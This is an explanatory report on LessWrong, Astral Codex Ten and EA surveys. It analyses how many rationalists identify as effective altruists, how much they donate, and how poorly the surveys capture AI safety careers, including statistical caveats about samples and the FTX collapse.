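# Effective Altruism, Charitable Giving and AI Safety Careers in Surveys of the Rationalist Community

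## Which surveys ask rationalists about altruism, giving and work?

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who study and practise better reasoning. They gather on the forum LessWrong, around Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten (earlier Slate Star Codex), and at local meetups. The community grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that began in 2006, and the Sequences, a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2024, people still most often said they had found LessWrong through Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

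Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find out how to do the most good with money and careers. Before picking a charity, its adherents compare whole problems, such as global poverty, animal welfare and the risks of AI, a step they call cause prioritisation. Some take well-paid jobs so they can donate much of their income ("earning to give"), while others work for modest salaries at organisations they think are important. The second group may donate very little, so donations alone are a poor test of whether somebody is an effective altruist.

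AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical research on alignment (getting systems to pursue what their designers intend), policy work, and support work for both. In this report, an AI safety career is paid work whose main aim is to reduce the risk of such harm. An engineer who builds a shop's recommendation system works in AI but not in AI safety, and the surveys do a poor job of separating jobs like this from AI safety careers.

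The three came to overlap through shared people and arguments. Yudkowsky was warning about advanced AI before LessWrong existed, and the forum's readers took up the subject. Effective altruists who were comparing causes encountered the same arguments, and some concluded that extra money and effort would do an unusual amount of good in that area. The overlap is only partial, though somewhat more than half of the respondents to LessWrong's 2024 survey considered themselves at least "sorta" members of the EA community.

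### Three families of survey

The oldest series of these surveys is the LessWrong census. Alexander started it and others took it over, according to *The LessWrong Community Census*, an introduction to the series. The bylines on LessWrong's *Surveys* page show that Alexander posted the results from 2009 to 2014, a user called namespace posted those of 2016, B Jacobs those of 2020, and a user called Screwtape those from 2022 onwards. The organiser posts a link, and anyone who sees it can answer. Screwtape acknowledged in *2022 Survey Results* (2023) having no way to prove that only LessWrong users take part. Respondents state how many years they have spent in the community, so an analyst can exclude newcomers.

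Alexander's own reader survey is much larger. Every subscriber to Astral Codex Ten (ACX) gets an email about it. Alexander said in the 2025 invitation that he wanted to learn who reads the blog and to try replicating findings from psychology. The questionnaire took 20 to 30 minutes, and five respondents chosen at random won a year's subscription. The respondents are blog readers, and many don't fully identify as rationalists. In 2025, 12.7% said they were Less Wrongers or rationalists and another 43.6% chose "sorta", so getting figures for rationalists requires filtering on that question first.

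The EA Survey covers the same overlap by surveying effective altruists, some of whom are rationalists. According to *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, a team from two small EA groups, .impact and Charity Science, released it in May 2014. The research group Rethink Priorities now runs it. Invitations go out through the EA Newsletter, the Centre for Effective Altruism's social media accounts and the EA Forum. The organisers explained in comments on *Announcing EA Survey 2022* that the message usually invites anybody who thinks of themselves "however loosely" as an effective altruist. The rationalist subgroup consists of respondents who first heard of EA through LessWrong or Alexander's blogs, or who say they belong to those communities. The organisers have also recruited on LessWrong, in the months shown in the table.

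| Year | LessWrong census (responses) | SSC/ACX survey (responses) | EA Survey (month of a call for responses on LessWrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | – | – |
| 2011 | 1,090 | – | – |
| 2012 | 1,195 | – | – |
| 2013 | 1,636 | – | – |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 649 | May |
| 2015 | – | – | December |
| 2016 | 3,083 | – | – |
| 2017 | about 300 | 5,500 | – |
| 2018 | – | 8,077 | May |
| 2019 | – | 8,171 | September |
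| 2020 | 61 | 8,043 | December |
| 2022 | 186 | 7,341 | – |
| 2023 | 558 | – | – |
| 2024 | 279 | 5,981 | – |
| 2025 | no published results | 5,975 | – |

The samples overlap. Of the 184 people in the 2022 census who answered the question about taking that year's ACX survey, 88 had taken it, so adding the survey series together would count many people twice. The year labels are also slightly misleading. Screwtape opened the "2022" census on 30 January 2023, and Alexander's "2025" survey closed around 5 January 2025, so the LessWrong census closest to it in time is the 2024 one.

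### What the questionnaires contain

The LessWrong census first included a question about EA identification in 2013, and Alexander repeated it in 2014. Both censuses also had a question about donations. The 2016 analysis has a part on charity and effective altruism. LessWrong's list has a call for responses to the 2017 census but no results post, and the 2020 survey was a demographic survey with 61 respondents. For the years between 2016 and 2022, the only large samples come from Alexander's readers and the EA Survey.

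The wording differs between families, and within the LessWrong census it differs from one year to the next.

| Subject | Wording or format | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| EA identification | "Do you identify as an effective altruist?" | two Slate Star Codex forms; ACX 2025 |
| EA identification | "Could you, however loosely, be described as 'an EA'?" | EA Survey 2014 |
| EA identification | a box to tick in a list of adjacent communities | LessWrong 2022 |
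| EA identification | member of the community: yes, sorta or no | LessWrong 2023 and 2024 |
| EA identification | a rating from 1 to 7 for "Effective Altruist" | LessWrong 2023 |
| Donations | dollars "donated to charity over the past year" | LessWrong 2023 and 2024; a similar item in 2022 |
| Causes | which causes respondents prioritise | EA Survey, for instance 2020 |
| Occupation | "What do you currently do?" | LessWrong 2023 and 2024; a similar item in 2022 |
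| Occupation | "In what field do you currently work or study?" | LessWrong 2023 and 2024; a similar item in 2022 |

These questions measure different things. Someone who gives a tenth of their income to malaria charities and has never been to an EA event might well "identify as" an effective altruist but deny being a member of the community. The phrase "however loosely" makes it even easier to say yes. A blank in the 2022 tick-box can mean either "no" or "skipped the question", so the percentage depends heavily on the choice of denominator.

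Alexander's wording of the EA question has changed the least. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey* put the question in a block on community identification, next to questions about transhumanism, feminism and neoreaction. A second form from Slate Star Codex repeated it word for word, and the wording was still the same in 2025. In the neighbouring question, "aspiring rationalist" became "rationalist", which may make a few modest people less likely to identify as one.

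Many respondents skip the question about giving. It is near the end of the LessWrong census, where 115 of 186 people answered it in 2022, 298 of 558 in 2023 and 160 of 279 in 2024. The response rate is somewhat higher in the EA Survey. Rethink Priorities found that 69.2% of respondents answered the main donation question in 2020, but only 20.9% answered anything about where the money went. The organisers later dropped the questions about individual charities to shorten the survey.

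Questions about causes appear mostly in the EA Survey. *Please Take the 2020 EA Survey* (2020), the invitation to that wave, lists causes among its main subjects, along with donations and how people get involved. The recent LessWrong censuses include no ranking of causes. The closest question is about the probability of a global catastrophe, which measures how likely respondents think a disaster is but not whether they would spend their next dollar on preventing one.

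### Did any LessWrong census ask about working in AI safety?

None of the 2022, 2023 and 2024 censuses asked directly about AI safety work. The nearest question, on field of work or study, has the option "Computers (AI)", which Screwtape carried over from earlier years. That option covers machine learning students, advertising engineers and alignment researchers alike. In the March 2025 write-up of the 2024 census, Screwtape remarked that AI work had probably already become practical computer work, the category next to it. A reader who commented on a draft of Alexander's survey on Astral Codex Ten worked with AI a lot but did no cutting-edge research, and could not tell which option to choose.

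No answer to the question about employment status identifies people who do AI safety work, because they work at for-profit laboratories, charities, universities and government institutes.

Two other items in the 2024 census come closer to identifying people who work on AI safety. In 2023, many respondents wrote in "AI safety" under other communities, which surprised Screwtape, and the 2024 form listed "AI Alignment" as a community, with the usual options of yes, sorta and no. Hobbyists can also tick "yes", so that answer doesn't show that someone has a job in the field. The 2024 form also had two free-text questions, which asked for the most important problem in the respondent's field and why they were not working on it. Someone who named alignment and then wrote "I am" is probably doing something about AI safety, perhaps as an employee, as a student or in their spare time. Screwtape also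 asked whether people had ever found a job or an employee through the community, but not what kind of job.

### The newest data

Screwtape opened the 2025 LessWrong census on 7 December 2025, closed it in January 2026 and planned to publish an analysis late that month. No results had appeared by June 2026, when LessWrong's list of survey posts ended with the call for responses. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) covers January to mid-April, when a winter survey's results would normally come out, but lists neither a 2026 ACX survey nor results. The latest published figures are therefore for late 2024 and early 2025.

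Outsiders can analyze some of the raw answers, because about 5,500 of the 5,975 respondents agreed to share theirs, as Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025*. Before releasing the file, Alexander deleted email addresses and some written answers, rounded ages to the nearest ten years, and replaced every income above $1,000,000 with that figure. The file released with Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* lists incomes above $1,000,000 only as "high". Both changes hide the exact incomes of the richest donors, who affect averages the most. Without the email addresses, outsiders can't use them to match a reader's answers from one year to the next. Commenters on the draft survey discussed other ways to match answers, such as a personal code kept in a text file or a scrambled version of the reader's email address, but expected that many people would lose their codes.

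### Who answers, and why the years are hard to compare

Nobody has a list of rationalists from which to draw a random sample, so each survey covers only people who saw an invitation and chose to answer, and the number who see it varies enormously. The 2016 "diaspora" census was also meant for the many LessWrong writers and readers who had moved to other blogs and forums. Responses doubled, from 1,503 in 2014 to 3,083, and the next census drew about 300. These swings mostly reflect who heard about the survey and chose to answer, since the community surely did not grow and shrink that much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of 1,500 forum regulars call themselves effective altruists and 10% of 1,500 diaspora readers do. A census that reaches both groups gives 20%. If the next one reaches only the regulars, it gives 30%, and effective altruism appears to have grown among rationalists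 although no one has changed their mind. The real gap between the two groups might be smaller, or might run the other way.

The same thing has happened on a smaller scale in recent years. Screwtape advertised the 2023 census in one place after another to see what response each would bring. About three-quarters of respondents came from LessWrong, a sixth from the chat service Discord, and 3% from a single podcast, *The Bayesian Conspiracy*. In 2024 Screwtape promoted the census less and the total halved. The share who had taken an earlier census rose from 25% in 2022 to 31% in 2023 and 52% in 2024, so comparisons across those years partly compare newcomers with veterans. Respondents are also unusually active. In 2024, 27% said a post of theirs had earned a front-page tag, a figure Screwtape did not believe was true of LessWrong users in general. People who donate a lot or work on AI safety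 may likewise be more willing than most to answer questions about those subjects, though none of the surveys can test this with their own data. A larger sample does not solve this problem. For a share near 30%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points with 279 respondents and about 1 point with 8,000, but the formula assumes a random sample, and neither the ACX surveys nor the LessWrong censuses use one.

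## How many respondents call themselves effective altruists?

When the LessWrong census offered only yes and no, 34.6% of those who answered called themselves effective altruists in 2013, 35.8% in 2014 and 39.2% in 2016. In 2023 Screwtape added a middle option, "sorta". Since then, just over a quarter have given an outright yes and about a third have answered "sorta". Among readers of Astral Codex Ten, many of whom have looser ties to the community, about one in eight gives an outright yes.

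The table leaves out people who skipped the question, so some of its percentages are higher than those in the original results posts.

| Survey | Question | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong 2013 | effective altruist, yes or no | 1,351 | 34.6% yes |
| LessWrong 2014 | self-identify, yes or no | 1,180 | 35.8% yes |
| LessWrong 2014 | take part in the EA community, yes or no | 1,178 | 16.2% yes |
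| LessWrong 2016 | self-identify, yes or no | 1,695 | 39.2% yes |
| LessWrong 2016 | take part in the EA community, yes or no | 1,704 | 18.4% yes |
| LessWrong 2022 | a box to tick | about 180 | about 41% ticked |
| LessWrong 2023 | member of the community | 542 | 28.2% yes, 34.7% sorta |
| LessWrong 2023 | rating from 1 to 7 | 469 | 44.3% chose 5 or more |
| LessWrong 2024 | member of the community | 265 | 26.0% yes, 30.6% sorta |
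| ACX 2025 | identify as an effective altruist | 5,530 | 11.9% yes, 33.5% sorta |

### The yes-or-no years

In 2013, 468 people said yes, 883 said no and 286 skipped the question. Alexander's results post put the yes share at 28.6%, which counts those who skipped the question in the total. *2014 Survey Results* reports 422 yes answers and 758 no answers (28.1% and 50.4% of everyone who took the survey). Alexander remarked there that the numbers had hardly changed despite "some impressive outreach by the EA community". Among those who answered the question, the yes share was 34.6% in 2013 and 35.8% in 2014.

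The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* overstates the rise since 2014 in the share of respondents calling themselves effective altruists, because it counts skipped answers differently for the two years. Its 39.2% for 2016 leaves out people who skipped the question, while the 28.1% printed for 2014 includes them in the total, which gives a rise of about 11 points. The analyst noticed that the 2014 percentages didn't add up to 100 and called the comparison doubtful. When both years are counted the same way, the rise is 3.5 points, just short of the 3.6 points that two random samples of those sizes would need to pass the usual test of significance. The gain in community participation likewise shrinks from 5.7 points to 2.2.

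If each year's total included the respondents who skipped the question, the trend would reverse, with shares of 28.6%, 28.1% and 21.6%. It is better to leave them out. In 2016, only about 1,700 of the 3,083 respondents answered the question on effective altruism, and about the same number answered an unrelated one on their interest in politics. Most of the others had probably abandoned a very long questionnaire, so their missing answers are little evidence of what they thought of EA.

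In both 2014 and 2016, fewer than half as many respondents said they took part in the EA community as called themselves effective altruists. At least 351 of the 665 people who identified as effective altruists in 2016 took no part in the community, so the label often describes only an outlook or a way of giving.

In *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014*, the essayist Gwern pooled two years of answers to study donations. Of the 1,766 people in the pooled data who answered the question, 564 (31.9%) called themselves effective altruists. This is lower than the figure for either year because Gwern dropped every 2014 respondent who reported having taken an earlier census, to avoid counting anyone twice. That left mostly newcomers for 2014. Of the 495 who answered the participation question, only 45 (9.1%) took part in the EA community, compared with 16.2% of the whole 2014 sample.

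The same file permits a rough estimate of how many respondents used the label. If the 2013 respondents in it said yes at the published rate, about a quarter of the 2014 newcomers called themselves effective altruists, compared with roughly two-fifths of those taking a second census. LessWrong may have persuaded people, or effective altruists may be more likely to stay or more willing to take surveys.

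Where a respondent spent time mattered as well. The 2016 analysis gives the share of effective altruists in each corner of the diaspora:

| Community, 2016 | People | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Hub | 99 | 86.9% |
| Rationalist Facebook | 151 | 58.9% |
| LessWrong meetups | 216 | 50.5% |
| Rationalist Tumblr | 352 | 49.7% |
| Slate Star Codex | 837 | 41.0% |
| LessWrong | 354 | 38.4% |
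| Hacker News | 253 | 36.0% |
| LessWrong chat channel | 77 | 24.7% |

Nearly the same percentage of respondents from the forum and from Alexander's blog called themselves effective altruists, so the diaspora readers who enlarged the 2016 sample probably changed the overall percentage little. But an organiser who recruited mainly at meetups and on Facebook would have found that half or more of the respondents called themselves effective altruists, and one who recruited in the chat channel would have found that a quarter did.

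### One sample, several percentages

In 2023 Screwtape asked the same respondents two questions about effective altruism. Of the 542 who said whether they considered themselves members of the EA community, 153 answered yes (28.2%), 188 "sorta" (34.7%) and 201 no (37.1%). Of the 469 who rated themselves from 1 to 7 on the identity "Effective Altruist", 208 chose 5 or more (44.3%) and 94 chose 6 or 7 (20.0%).

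A writer could accurately report from this one census that 20%, 28%, 44% or 63% of respondents are effective altruists, depending on where they draw the line. The 63% combines the "yes" and "sorta" answers, and is almost exactly the share who rated themselves 4 or higher. The cutoff matters this much because many respondents identify only partly with effective altruism, and 4 and 5 were the two most common ratings.

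The middle option also makes the 2016 result hard to compare with later ones. Respondents in 2016 who felt "sorta" like effective altruists had to pick yes or no, and there is no record of how they split. If the 2023 respondents had faced the same choice, the yes share would have been between 28.2% (if every "sorta" became a no) and 62.9% (if every one became a yes). This ignores the difference between identifying with a movement and belonging to its community. The share would have matched the 39.2% of 2016 if about a third of the "sorta" group had said yes. For 2024, the matching proportion is 43%. Both proportions are plausible, so these figures cannot show whether effective altruism became more or less popular on LessWrong after 2016.

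The average rating for "Effective Altruist" was 4.0, the middle of the scale, while "Rationalist" averaged 5.4. More than half of those who rated themselves as rationalists chose 6 or 7. Higher ratings for "Rationalist" are expected in a LessWrong survey, but the gap is large, close to one standard deviation. For most respondents, effective altruism is a secondary identity or not one at all.

These respondents are also reluctant to label themselves in general. In 2024 Screwtape included LessWrong itself in the LessWrong census's list of communities, and only 45.5% of respondents said they were members. Another 42.4% said "sorta" and 12.1% said no. By comparison, the 26.0% who gave an outright yes for effective altruism looks fairly high.

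### Alexander's readers

In the 2025 ACX survey, 656 readers (11.9%) said they identified as effective altruists, 1,851 said "sorta" and 3,023 said no. With this many responses, the formal margin of error on the 11.9% is less than one percentage point.

The shares of respondents who identify as effective altruists and as rationalists are much closer on the blog than on the forum. Among blog readers, 12.7% give an unqualified yes when asked if they are a Less Wronger or rationalist, and almost as many do when asked if they are an effective altruist. But "sorta" rationalists outnumber "sorta" effective altruists by about ten percentage points.

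LessWrong respondents in late 2024 were more than twice as likely as ACX readers to give an outright yes. The comparison is rough, because Screwtape asked whether respondents belonged to the effective altruist community, while Alexander asked whether they identified as effective altruists. Membership seems the stricter test, and if it is, the real gap is wider than the one in the table.

The share identifying as effective altruists was probably lower in 2025 than in 2016, when it was 41.0% among members of the Slate Star Codex community. To match that, 87% of the 2025 readers who answered "sorta" would have to say yes if they had to choose between yes and no, which seems like too many. But the 2016 figure covers people who took a LessWrong survey and considered themselves part of that community, whereas Alexander's own survey goes to every subscriber. The wider group would be expected to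 have a lower share even if no individual's view had changed.

### How large a change could the census detect?

Between the 2023 and 2024 censuses the outright yes fell from 28.2% to 26.0%. For two random samples, the gap that would count as statistically significant at the usual 5% level is

1.96 × √(0.282 × 0.718 / 542 + 0.260 × 0.740 / 265) ≈ 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. The observed fall is a third of that. The share saying no rose by more, from 37.1% to 43.4%, but the threshold for that comparison is 7.2 points and the rise was 6.3.

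Chance variation would hide a true change of exactly 6.5 points about half the time. A change would have to be a bit over 9 points for the census to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Showing that a fall of 2.2 points was real would take more than 3,000 answers in each of the two years. No LessWrong census has had that many answers to this question. The most was 1,695, in 2016.

All of this assumes random samples, but recruiting differed between the two years. The share of respondents who said they did not belong to the forecasting community rose from 51.0% in 2023 to 61.8% in 2024, a larger change than the one for effective altruism and well past the threshold for statistical significance. A different mix of respondents is at least as likely to explain this rise as a decline in forecasting's appeal, and it could also explain the smaller change in the EA figure.

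### Why people who like the ideas decline the label

In 2016, most respondents who said they were not effective altruists still liked the movement. Nearly nine in ten respondents knew what effective altruism was. Of the 1,701 who gave an opinion of it, 1,344 (79%) were positive or mostly positive, and under 6% were negative or mostly negative. Only 665 respondents called themselves effective altruists, so at least 679 liked the movement but did not take the label, about two-thirds of everyone who declined it.

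Some people much closer to the movement also don't call themselves effective altruists. In the 2016 table, 13 of the 99 members of the Effective Altruism Hub, a website built for effective altruists, did not identify as one. Hurford and colleagues found in 2014 that 813 respondents to their survey of the movement, or 70.9%, described themselves as effective altruists, while nearly three in ten did not. The 2018 EA Survey reached 3,537 people, and its demographic report, *EA Survey 2018 Series*, covers the 2,607 who identified as effective altruists and remained after data cleaning. The organisers called people who broadly subscribe to the ideas without taking the label "subscribers", and those who take it "identifiers".

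Modesty is one reason people don't call themselves effective altruists. A commenter on *EA Survey Series 2018* likened the question to "do you identify as a good person" and said they would not answer yes, however much they donated or however much good their career did, because it would feel "a bit presumptuous and arrogant". Someone who gives away a fifth of their salary could therefore still answer no.

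The 2023 census offers a rough check on this, because Screwtape also had respondents rate themselves on "Good Person". The average was 4.8, against 4.0 for "Effective Altruist". On "Good Person", 63% chose 5 or more, so most respondents were willing to call themselves good on an anonymous form. Modesty may still hold some people back, since "effective altruist" claims more than "altruist" alone, but a general shyness about claiming virtue cannot explain why so many more people accepted "Good Person" than "Effective Altruist".

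Others feel they have not earned the name. One respondent to the 2013 census was on the fence, then remembered giving nothing to charity that year and decided against the label despite agreeing with the philosophy. If many people reason this way, comparing giving by identifiers and non-identifiers is partly circular, because people who don't give have classed themselves as non-identifiers. Not everyone reasons this way, though. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Alexander recalled having once been the sort of person who wrote enthusiastically about effective altruism and put down $0 on the survey.

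A third group accepts the principle but objects to the movement and its institutions. Another commenter argued that if effective altruism only meant being effective in one's altruism, it would be ridiculous for under a third of LessWrong readers to identify as effective altruists, and asked what the other 71.4% could possibly think. The commenter's answer was that the movement carries "all sorts of baggage" beyond that idea. (The 71.4% is too high, because it includes the 17.5% who skipped the question.) Someone can buy malaria nets on a charity evaluator's advice and still want nothing to do with EA conferences, organisations or leaders, without contradiction. How common this is remains a guess. The closest measure is the 2016 opinion question, asked six years before the movement's worst scandal, on which 99 of 1,701 people took a negative view.

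In 2016, about 30% of respondents reported moral anxiety over effective altruism, and another 11% did too but said they worried about everything. Among the 1,486 people in the analysis, about half of the anxious ones identified as effective altruists, compared with 32% of the rest. Anxiety might push people towards the movement, or taking its demands seriously might make people anxious.

### Did the collapse of FTX change the figures?

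FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, failed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was convicted of fraud a year later. He had been the best-known example of earning to give and one of effective altruism's largest funders, so the scandal was more likely than any other single event to make people stop calling themselves effective altruists.

The LessWrong censuses are poorly timed for measuring how FTX's collapse affected identification with effective altruism. The "2022" census opened about eleven weeks after the collapse, so all three recent censuses came after it, and the last large one before it was in 2016. (The 2017 census has no published results, and the 2020 one drew only 61 people.) The series therefore provides almost no data on changes in identification during the six years between, including any growth in the movement while FTX money was flowing.

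*2022 Survey Results* reports that 74 people, or 71.2%, ticked the box for effective altruism, but this percentage is not directly comparable with the 28.2% in the next census. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the movement lost more than half its LessWrong following in a year. The 71.2% is a share of 104 people, evidently those who ticked any community at all. About 180 people answered the questions on meetups just before it, and if the same number saw the list of communities, the share is about 41%.

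That 41% is the most useful figure for the test. In early 2023, with the scandal still in the news, about the same share of LessWrong respondents ticked the box as had said yes in 2016. The format was different, the sample was small enough for the figure to be off by seven points through chance alone, and it leaned towards committed users of the site. Despite these limitations, a mass abandonment of the label should have been visible in the results, but it wasn't.

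A slower decline is harder to rule out. Veterans made up 52% of the 2024 sample, up from 31% the year before. If they were still as much more likely than other respondents to be effective altruists as they seem to have been in 2014, that change alone should have raised the yes share by three or four points, but the share fell by two. Someone who believes FTX did lasting damage could reasonably cite this. However, the argument relies on a ten-year-old pattern and a fall well within the range of chance, and it wouldn't separate the effect of FTX from that of anything else that happened in 2024.

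These figures would not include people who left LessWrong in disgust or never came because of the scandal. Alexander's readers would provide a more precise test, because his question has kept its wording and, with 5,500 answers on each side of November 2022, a fall of little more than one percentage point would be detectable.

### Traffic between LessWrong and effective altruism

LessWrong was once one of the main ways people discovered effective altruism. Of the 813 self-described effective altruists in the 2014 EA Survey, 255 (31.4%) had heard of EA through LessWrong. This figure is easy to confuse with the share of LessWrong respondents who called themselves effective altruists that year, which was 35.8%. The two are percentages of different groups and could have differed widely.

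The 31.4% may also be too high. The survey team invited people on LessWrong to take part, and Hurford and colleagues warned that they might have reached some groups more thoroughly than others, since nobody knows the movement's true make-up.

The share of effective altruists who first heard of the movement through LessWrong has fallen since then, as the movement developed its own ways of reaching people, such as the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The number may not have fallen. If LessWrong had introduced only a tenth of the 2,607 people who identified as effective altruists in the 2018 survey, that would still have been about 260 people, slightly more than in 2014.

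Few respondents came in the other direction, from EA sites to LessWrong, and most of those who did came recently. In the 2023 census, 21 of 523 people had found LessWrong through an EA site (4.0%), and in 2024 it was 13 of 260 (5.0%), an increase too small to be meaningful with so few people. Screwtape also tabulated referrals for respondents who had been in the community for five years or less. That group includes 20 of the 21 people from 2023, who make up 6.6% of it. Of the 42 people in the 2024 census who had arrived within the past year, three had come from an EA site, nine from Alexander's blog and eight from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

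## How much do respondents give, and do effective altruists give more?

Most people who answer the LessWrong census give little to charity, and a few give a lot. In the three censuses since 2022, the median amount given over the past year was $100, $100 and $300, while the mean ranged from about $4,900 to $10,700. In both 2013 and 2016, effective altruists gave on average four to five times as much as other respondents. But the typical effective altruist in 2013 and 2014 gave only about $60 more than the typical respondent who did not identify as one.

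### Gifts reported in the LessWrong censuses

| Census | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,265 | – | $1,168 | 35.6% |
| 2013, plus newcomers from 2014 | 1,599 | $50 | $1,071 | 25% to 50% |
| 2016 | 820 | $353 | $2,915 | apparently left out |
| 2022 | 115 | $100 | $4,879 | 25% to 50% |
| 2023 | 298 | $100 | $10,733 | 25% to 50% |
| 2024 | 160 | $300 | $7,085 | 25% to 50% |

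For the last three censuses, Screwtape published quartiles instead of a count of non-donors. The bottom quartile is $0 and the median is above $0 in all three, so between a quarter and a half of those who answered gave nothing. The second row comes from a file in which Gwern combined the 2013 respondents with the 2014 respondents who were new to the census.

The 2016 median of $353 probably covers only donors, so it may not reflect a more generous year. The most common answer that year was $100. If a third of respondents had given nothing, as in 2013, the most common answer would have been $0, so the analyst seems to have left the zeros out. Another comparison in the same analysis covers 1,486 people, rather than the 820 used for the median. Their average gift was $958, a third of the mean in the table.

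Excluding 2016, the median amount given rose from $50 to $300 in about ten years, unadjusted for inflation. Respondents also got older and richer, with the median age rising from 25 to 32 and the median income from $33,000 to $65,000. Giving grew much faster than that among the more generous. A gift of $400 was enough to reach the top quarter in 2013 and 2014, but the threshold was $3,300 in *2022 Survey Results*, $2,000 in 2023 and $5,000 in 2024.

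The rise in the median from 2023 to 2024 may be chance. For a random sample of 160, the 95% confidence interval for the median runs from roughly the 68th smallest gift to the 93rd. Amounts rise steeply there, since the 40th smallest gift was $0 and the 120th was about $5,000. The rise may also reflect a change in who responded, because people who had taken earlier censuses made up a much larger share of the 2024 sample.

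Missing answers are a bigger problem. In 2023, 260 of the 558 respondents gave no figure. If all of them had given nothing, the median for the whole census would be $0. But they may just as well have disliked discussing money, or given up on a long form before reaching the question.

Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten survey had a much larger sample, but he released the results as a form summary and data files, without a written analysis of donations.

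### The largest gift of 2023

In 2023 the mean gift was $10,732.70, which was 107 times the median. The 298 answers add up to about $3.2 million. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread around the mean, was $116,676. The size of the largest gift can be roughly estimated from these figures.

Among n answers with standard deviation s, no single answer can exceed the mean by more than s(n − 1)/√n. For 2023 that is

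116,676 × 297 / √298 ≈ 2,007,000,

so nobody reported giving more than about $2.02 million.

The largest gift also has a lower limit. The sum of the squared gifts cannot exceed the largest gift multiplied by the total, because no gift is bigger than the largest. The sum of squares is (n − 1)s² + n × mean², or about 4.08 × 10¹², and dividing it by the $3.2 million total gives $1.27 million. The largest reported gift was therefore between $1.27 million and $2.02 million, which is 40% to 63% of everything the 298 respondents reported.

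The upper end of that range is more likely. If one person gave $2.0 million, the other 297 gave about $4,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about $15,600. These figures are close to the previous census's mean of $4,879 and standard deviation of $13,381. Two gifts of slightly over $1.4 million each would also fit, but then everyone else would have given about $1,200 on average, far below the 2022 and 2024 figures.

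The $2.0 million gift might be real, a joke or a typing error. The same formula, applied to the income question, shows that nobody reported an income above about $1.84 million. If the gift was real, the donor must have given away more than they earned that year or left the income question blank.

No single answer dominates the 2024 census this way, because no gift exceeded $200,000. But Screwtape's breakdown by size shows that 17 of the 160 gave more than $15,000, and the other published figures imply that those 17 gave at least 70% of the total.

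### Giving in the EA Survey and among the public

The EA Survey has median donations for more years. In the table below, newcomers are people who joined the movement in the year they took the survey, so they had not yet joined when they made the previous year's donations.

| Gifts made in | Median | Median without newcomers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $333 | – | – |
| 2015 | $250 | – | – |
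| 2016 | $655 | – | – |
| 2017 | – | $832 | – |
| 2018 | $684 | $990 | $9,370 |
| 2019 | $528 | $761 | $7,516 |

The figures for 2015 and 2016 come from the same survey of 1,019 people, which Huw Thomas wrote up. A change in who took part therefore cannot explain most of that rise, though many respondents may have discovered effective altruism, finished a degree or found a job in between.

The EA Survey's data on donation amounts end with gifts made in 2019. The organisers have not asked about amounts since the 2020 survey because they were short of space, the information is sensitive, and other sources already cover the community's total giving. The survey therefore has no data on whether or how the collapse of FTX affected the amounts ordinary effective altruists gave.

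Rethink Priorities put the median share of income donated in 2018 at 3.23%, and 20% of respondents gave a tenth or more. The median share for 2019 was 2.96%. Here too, a few people gave most of the money. In 2018, 1.3% of donors gave 57% of the total. In 2019, the same percentage, about 15 people, gave 60%, and without them the mean donation would have been about $3,000 instead of $7,516.

These medians are well above those of the LessWrong census, and above the $100 that LessWrong's effective altruists reported in 2013 and 2014. People who answer a survey run by the effective altruism movement probably take part in it, whereas many of LessWrong's effective altruists do not. Skipped questions also affect the EA Survey's medians less. In 2020, 55.5% of all respondents reported donating, so the median would stay above $0 even if everyone who skipped the question had given nothing.

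*As Americans scale back on charitable giving* (Pollard and Sanders, 2025) reports on a poll of US adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In early December 2025, about half said they had already made their charitable contributions for the year, and 18% said they had given and would give again before the year ended. Between half and two-thirds had therefore given something, compared with 64% on LessWrong in 2013 and 80% of those who answered the question in the 2020 EA Survey.

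LessWrong respondents as a whole were therefore about as likely to give as American adults are now. But they were much younger, and 40% of those in the 2013–14 file were students. A fair comparison would need giving rates for Americans of the same ages and incomes.

### Effective altruists and everyone else

In the 2013 census, 412 effective altruists gave an average of $2,503, 4.8 times the average of $523 among the 853 other respondents. Effective altruists were a third of those who answered and gave 70% of the money.

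Combining the subgroup averages in the 2016 analysis gives a similar result. The 563 effective altruists gave an average of about $1,840 and the 923 others about $421, a ratio of 4.4 to 1. The comparison excludes the roughly 10% of respondents who said they worried about everything.

Screwtape's results posts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 do not separate effective altruists' gifts from other people's, so the newest published comparison is ten years old. Anyone could make a new one from the public data files, but in 2023 whichever group included the million-dollar donor would have the higher mean, so a comparison for that year would have to use medians or cap large gifts.

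### The claim that the median effective altruist gave $0

Averages like these did not impress the pseudonymous critic su3su2u1. Writing about the effective altruists they knew, su3su2u1 said that, judging from a search for surveys, the median charitable donation of an effective altruist on LessWrong "was 0". If true, this would be embarrassing for a movement that urges people to give, even if the mean were high, because a few rich donors could raise the mean while most members gave nothing.

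Alexander replied that many effective altruists were students or trainees who had not started earning properly, and gave himself as an example. He was training as a doctor and gave 10% of his salary, about $5,000 a year. Five years earlier he would have reported $0, and once qualified he hoped to eventually give perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 a year.

This reply explains the critic's number on the assumption that it is correct. Gwern checked the number in an essay posted to LessWrong in May 2015 and found that it was wrong. In the 2013 and 2014 data, the median gift was $100 among effective altruists and $42.50 among everyone else.

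Nobody in the discussion under *LW survey*, the LessWrong version of the essay, could say where the $0 came from. Gwern guessed that the cause was a coding error or software that counted blanks as zeros. Counting blanks as zeros would produce a median of $0 for the whole 2013 census, because 371 of the 1,636 respondents gave no figure and 450 reported donating nothing, which together make 50.2%.

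It would not do so for the effective altruists. Of the 468 who claimed the label in 2013, 56 gave no figure. Even if the rest were as likely as other respondents to have given nothing, blanks and zeros together would make up only 43%. The critic may have applied a faulty figure for all of LessWrong to effective altruists.

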